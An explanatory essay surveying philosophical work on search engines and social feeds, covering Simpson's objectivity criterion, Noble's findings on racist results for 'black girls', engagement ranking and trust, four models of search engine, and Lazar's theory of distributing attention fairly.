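In 2012 the philosopher Thomas Simpson gave a more modest account, which Simon Knight summarises and criticises in the Institute of Network Cultures' *Evaluating Google as an Epistemic Tool* (2012). ("Epistemic" means related to knowledge.) Simpson calls a search engine a "surrogate expert". It does part of the job of a well-informed friend who may not know the answer but knows whom to ask. Its results indicate that a page is a good place to look, but not that what the page says is true.

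Engineers already used two measures of how well an engine does this. *Precision* is the share of returned pages that are relevant, and *recall* is the share of all relevant pages that the engine returns. If eight of ten results are relevant and the web holds 400 relevant pages, precision is 80 per cent and recall is 2 per cent. Simpson adds three criteria. *Timeliness* is how quickly a searcher gets to a relevant result, so an engine does best when its first result is relevant. *Authority prioritisation* means putting credible sources first. *Objectivity* requires the order of results to be "a defensible judgement about the relative relevance of available online reports".

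Simpson illustrates objectivity with a search for important philosophers. Suppose all the results are relevant, but German philosophers fill the top third of the list and French philosophers the bottom third. If the French philosophers are just as important, that order is unjustified.

Simpson argues that personalisation makes results less objective, because an engine that adapts to people's past clicks will show them the agreeable part of a subject as if it were the whole. Only "epistemic saints", who look for opposing views every time they search, avoid this problem. He advises people to turn personalisation off or use an engine such as DuckDuckGo. He also sees a case for regulation, because objective results are a public good.

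The reasoning is sound if engines adapt to people's opinions, but Hannak and colleagues found very little sign that Google did. Simpson's worry applies better to feeds. His remedies would also not change how the wording of a query affects its results. As Knight points out, "Al Gore liar" and "Al Gore inconvenient truth" will bring up different pages on any engine.

Knight doubts that personalisation is bad in itself. Someone who asks whether there is a restaurant obviously means one nearby, and a good informant would assume that. Knight contrasts this with two neighbours who both look up a civil rights leader. One of them gets more pages by white supremacists because a racist housemate uses the same connection. He suggests that the cases differ in whether the searcher would accept the assumption behind the results. He proposes that search engines show their assumptions, for instance by visibly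 adding a postcode to the query. This is easy for restaurants, but Knight admits it is harder to imagine Google telling people that it chose a page because they seem to be racists.

He also argues that objectivity adds nothing to the other criteria, since a biased list must either leave out relevant pages or rank weak sources above strong ones. But recall measures only how many of the relevant pages a list includes. If 400 pages are relevant, a first page of ten results must leave out at least 390, and recall is the same whether the missing pages represent a mixture of views or all take one side. Simpson needs objectivity to tell these cases apart.

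Simpson's approach also explains how a search engine can fail a user who is happy with it. *Answering machines*, a paper in the philosophy journal *Inquiry*, argues that search engines are subject to standards of knowledge that do not depend on users' goals and are distinct from moral and political standards. These standards of knowledge matter most when people use search to check what they have read elsewhere. De Villiers-Botha returns to Simpson's question for this reason in *Re-assessing Google as Epistemic Tool in the Age of Personalisation*, noting that people who follow digital literacy advice and check a doubtful social media post against other sources will very likely look for those sources on Google.

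### What Noble found when she searched for Black girls

In *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), the information scholar Safiya Noble describes searching Google for "black girls" around 2010, while looking for things that might interest her stepdaughter and nieces. The first result was a pornographic site. In a search she recorded in September 2011, pornography still dominated the first page, although nothing in the query referred to sex. Noble reports that by August 2012 Google had changed its algorithm and pornography no longer came first in searches for Black girls, but it still did in searches for some other groups, such as Latina and Asian girls.

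Noble argues that such results are more than isolated errors. Google earns its money from advertising, so it has reason to favour what sells. The pornography industry can pay for search engine optimisation, while Black girls have no comparable means of influencing what appears in searches for "Black girls". The ranking therefore reproduces an old racist stereotype. Because people think of Google as a neutral tool, like a public library, they may take the stereotype for fact.

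Google's founders predicted something similar in 1998. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Search Engines and Ethics* quotes their claim that engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". But Google later separated paid listings from ordinary results, so nobody could buy the top ordinary result for "black girls". Noble's argument therefore depends on less direct influences, such as optimisation and a company's choice of what to fix first.

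One reply is that search results reflect the web and its users. Gillespie gives an example that seems to fit. When people searched for "she invented", Google suggested "he invented" instead. "He" came before "invented" far more often than "she" did across the web, so the software treated the query as a typing error. This did not require anyone at Google to hold a view about women inventors, and Gillespie says Google was much less sexist here than the rest of us. On this view, pornography came first because there was a lot of it and people clicked on it.

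Noble answers that a company is responsible for its search results if it chooses what they show. Google removes Nazi material where the law requires it, and it changed the results for "Black girls" after those results became an embarrassment, so it could have acted sooner. Ten results also can't reflect the whole web, because they are selected from millions of pages by a rule that Google chose.

This answer rebuts the claim that Google had no choice, but it does not establish how much of the original result came from commercial pressure. A non-profit engine that ranked pages by clicks and links might have returned much the same list. Noble's recorded searches are good evidence of what Google showed, but she had no access to the ranking system, so she could not separate the effect of optimisation from that of ordinary users' clicks. Her case against advertising depends on how much commercial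 pressure shaped the results, but she can hold Google responsible without knowing that.

Habgood-Coote, in *Search Engines, White Ignorance, and the Social Epistemology of Technology*, builds on Noble but thinks "algorithmic bias" is the wrong description. He treats racist results as part of what the philosopher Charles Mills called white ignorance, the false beliefs and gaps in knowledge about race that a society maintains because they suit its dominant group. He also regards search engines as systems for classifying information rather than sources of testimony. A library that shelved every book on Black girls under pornography would mislead its readers without stating anything false. If Habgood-Coote is right, correcting the algorithm would only partly solve the problem, because the pages, links and clicks it uses come from the same society.

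### Is ranking pushing aside better ways of earning trust?

Helen Nissenbaum, who had worried in 2000 about sites missing from search indexes, later turned to what ranking does to trust. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Benjamin Laufer and Nissenbaum argue that false and hateful posts are only a symptom of the trouble with feeds. Their main argument has four steps:

1. People learn almost everything they know from others, so they need processes that reliably separate true claims from false ones.
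2. Societies have developed such processes over long periods, including peer review, court trials and editorial checks, and have adjusted them when they failed.
3. Engagement ranking aims at attention instead. The posts it promotes may be true, but "only accidentally".
4. Engagement ranking now does much of the selecting that the older processes did, and pushes them aside.

If this is right, feeds weaken people's reasons for what they believe even when the posts they show are accurate. Deleting bad posts would not help much, because the ranking would keep promoting new ones.

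Laufer and Nissenbaum give the example of someone who believes that Donald Trump won the 2020 election because he said so on Twitter and many posts in her feed agreed. Those posts are weak evidence, however many there are, because Twitter selected them to hold her attention. The rules for registering voters, supervising polling stations and counting ballots, by contrast, exist to find out who won, and people can criticise and fix them when they don't work.

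A platform can weaken a process such as attribution without opposing it. The Associated Press lets reporters use anonymous sources only under extra conditions, including a manager's approval and an explanation in the article of why the source is credible. Readers can then judge where a claim came from. Twitter, however, apparently penalised posts that linked to other sites, so someone who wanted attention for a scientific chart did better to post a picture of it without the link. That left readers no easy way to find the study.

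A ranking may suit one purpose and not another. Reddit orders posts by users' votes, which is a reasonable way to find a good joke but a poor way to establish the risks of a vaccine or the number of dead in a distant war.

The argument is weakest at its third step, which infers from a process's aims that the process is unreliable. Newspapers also wanted readers and advertisers, yet Laufer and Nissenbaum count the established ones among the trustworthy sources. If a newspaper with mixed motives can be reliable, a feed might be too, and only measurement could settle whether it is. Laufer and Nissenbaum largely accept this. They don't want to restore the power of old elites, and they allow that an automated system could earn trust by performing well. So the argument puts the burden on companies to show that their rankings work, but it does not prove that feeds inform people worse than newspapers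 did.

Evidence for the fourth step is mixed. X's algorithm cut the share of posts from news organisations by more than half, which is a fairly literal form of displacement. Laufer and Nissenbaum compare algorithmic amplification to an invasive species that chokes out what was there before. But many people still go straight to news sites, so the displacement is incomplete. Counts of posts and visits would also miss a loss of trust in sound processes. If people come to regard an honest vote count as one more opinion in the feed, the public will not know who won, even if the count is accurate.

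### One query and four kinds of search engine

Coghlan and colleagues ask what a good search engine would do. They take their method from medical ethics, where Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel described several ways a doctor can treat a patient's wishes, from supplying facts to deciding what is best. Coghlan and colleagues describe four models of search engine: Customer Servant, Librarian, Journalist and Teacher. Each goes further than the one before in interpreting or overriding what the user typed.

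One of their examples is a search for the false claim "COVID-19 vaccination alters DNA in humans". The searcher may believe it, fear that it is true or want to refute it for a worried relative.

A Customer Servant engine takes the query literally and does not guess what the person wants. It returns pages that contain the query's words, whether they make the claim or debunk it. Boolean search, which uses operators such as AND and NOT, has worked like this since the 1950s. Lawyers and medical researchers still use it because they can see why each document appeared. On the web, it would give our searcher a huge number of unranked pages. It would also miss a page that debunks the rumour but uses "genes" where the query uses "DNA".

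A Librarian engine estimates what the person is looking for. It may use earlier searchers' clicks, the person's location and perhaps their search history, so it would probably find the page about genes. But it does not check whether pages are true. If most people who typed this query clicked on pages that support the rumour, those pages would rise in the results. Coghlan and colleagues think that today's engines treat most queries this way.

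A Journalist engine puts some accurate pages near the top, even if the person seems to want something else. Pages that spread the rumour move down, but a determined reader can still find them. Engineers can build one by adding a program to reorder the Librarian's results. Bing took a step in this direction in 2017, when it began showing several points of view on questions such as "is hot yoga good for you?"

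A Teacher engine is meant to educate. It might fill the first few pages with expert explanations of the vaccines and of the origins of vaccine panics, along with scholarly work on why people reason badly. It might completely hide pages that support the rumour. Staff could also set some results by hand, for example by always putting the national health authority first for "covid cases today".

Coghlan and colleagues weigh people's freedom to choose what they read against the harm misinformation can do. They do not settle on one approach, but their reasoning leans towards the Journalist in a pandemic. John Stuart Mill held that society may restrict a person's liberty only to prevent harm to others. Covid is contagious, so someone who acts on a false rumour can endanger other people, and moving the rumour down the page is a small restriction. The Teacher seems excessive to them because most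 people wanted to protect their families and did not want to study virology.

Even the Journalist engine needs somebody to decide which pages are harmful. No staff could read the whole web, so a machine learning system would have to apply the chosen definition of harm, and it would sometimes rank a harmful page at the top or a good one far down. Experts had to correct some of what they said early in the pandemic, so a Teacher engine could have hidden a page that later turned out to be right. The argument from harm is also hard to confine to epidemics, since false claims about history or politics can hurt people too. Coghlan and colleagues note that some would welcome this wider use, while others think a democracy is robust enough not to need it.

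*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* argues against centralisation in itself. It says that treating AI as a better intermediary than people risks harming the human intermediaries citizens rely on, and it argues for a system in which many human intermediaries contest one another's claims. A Teacher engine used by most of a country would be hard to contest, because its users would seldom see what it had left out.

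Coghlan and colleagues expect something like the Teacher to become the default for search engines based on language models, because such a system usually gives one answer and omits the rest. For the query about DNA, a short answer that the vaccines do not alter it may be the most useful result. A short answer is less useful where experts disagree, because it may leave out the disagreement.

### Lazar on sharing out attention

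*Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*, by the political philosopher Seth Lazar and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, starts with everyone who speaks or listens online, whereas all four models start with one person and one query. Lazar argues that principles of free speech mainly specify when the powerful should leave speakers alone. They offer little guidance to platforms, which can't leave communication alone because any design makes some posts easier to find than others. Because publishing costs almost nothing, attention has become the scarce good, and distributing it among moral equals raises a question of justice.

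Lazar wants platforms to serve interests people have whatever their politics, such as being heard, learning about the world and finding others like themselves. One of these is a group interest that Lazar calls civic robustness, the ability of people subject to some power to find one another and hold it to account. To do this, they need accurate information and need to know that others have it too. A thousand tenants may each know their landlord is breaking the law, but they will not organise if each thinks the others are content.

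Lazar adapts two principles from the philosopher John Rawls. The first is that speakers should have a fair chance to reach an audience, as applicants should have a fair chance at a job. Their chances may depend on talent and effort but not on race. The second is that platforms should serve audiences from groups that society already disadvantages at least as well as other audiences. These principles can conflict, and Lazar would let a platform give speakers less equal chances if audiences gained enough from it.

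Lazar rejects chronological feeds as a way of avoiding such judgements. They treat posts equally, but they leave users to do the sorting and prevent a platform from drawing many people's attention to the same abuse of power. Ferguson is a difficult case for this view because, on Tufekci's account, Twitter's chronological feed helped a public to form, while Facebook's ranking hindered this. Lazar could reply that Facebook ranked posts for the wrong purpose, but nobody has yet tested a feed that ranks posts for the purpose he proposes.

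Applying the theory also seems to require more of companies that Lazar thinks already have too much power. Someone would have to decide which groups are disadvantaged and which posts help people trust one another. Lazar does not think users' consent gives a company the right to make these decisions, because platforms also affect people who never joined. He wants democratic authorisation. Without it, a company that adopted his principles would have better aims but still lack the authority he says it needs.

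### Where a designer would have to choose

Suppose two pages accurately explain why the vaccine does not alter DNA, one by the national health agency and the other by nurses who work with migrant families. The nurses' page uses plainer language and scores very slightly lower. A designer who follows the Journalist model can always put the agency's page first, since the searcher gets an accurate answer either way.

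Lazar's principles give the designer a reason to put the nurses first in some searches. The small difference in quality between the pages hardly justifies giving one of them nearly all the readers. The designer should also check whether migrant families understand the answers they get, because an average score for all users could hide the fact that they don't.

The two approaches also differ over complaints against an authority. Suppose some patients have a real side effect that the agency has not yet recognised. A Teacher engine would probably bury their posts under expert pages, and a Journalist engine might also rank them lower. Civic robustness is a reason to help these patients find one another, because they may have to press the agency to investigate. But a feed that helped them would also help people who wrongly blame the vaccine for an illness, and Lazar gives no way to tell the two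 groups apart in advance.

A designer who judges pages one at a time will also miss harms that build up across many pages. Lazar imagines a man trapped in a tank who will drown if it holds more than 700 litres of water, and a thousand people who each pour in one litre. Similarly, mocking posts about a nurse at a vaccine clinic may each be trivial, but hundreds of them together can drive her offline. Lazar thinks banning the individual posters would be disproportionate. He would have the platform show fewer of the posts, because the platform brought them together.

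The four roles are the better guide when someone has asked a clear question. A person with a high fever who asks which clinic is open needs the nearest open one, and fairness between clinics is no reason to show another. Lazar's theory suits feeds better, because users don't enter a query stating what they need and the company must choose between speakers anyway.

More accurate software would remove many of the objections to a Teacher engine, but not the objection that it is paternalistic. It would do less to satisfy Lazar. He imagines an advanced AI that governs all public communication, serves everyone's interests and shares the benefits fairly, and he still asks what gives it the right to rule. A designer who takes that question seriously would have to give the public some say over the ranking rule, even if the ranking never made a mistake.
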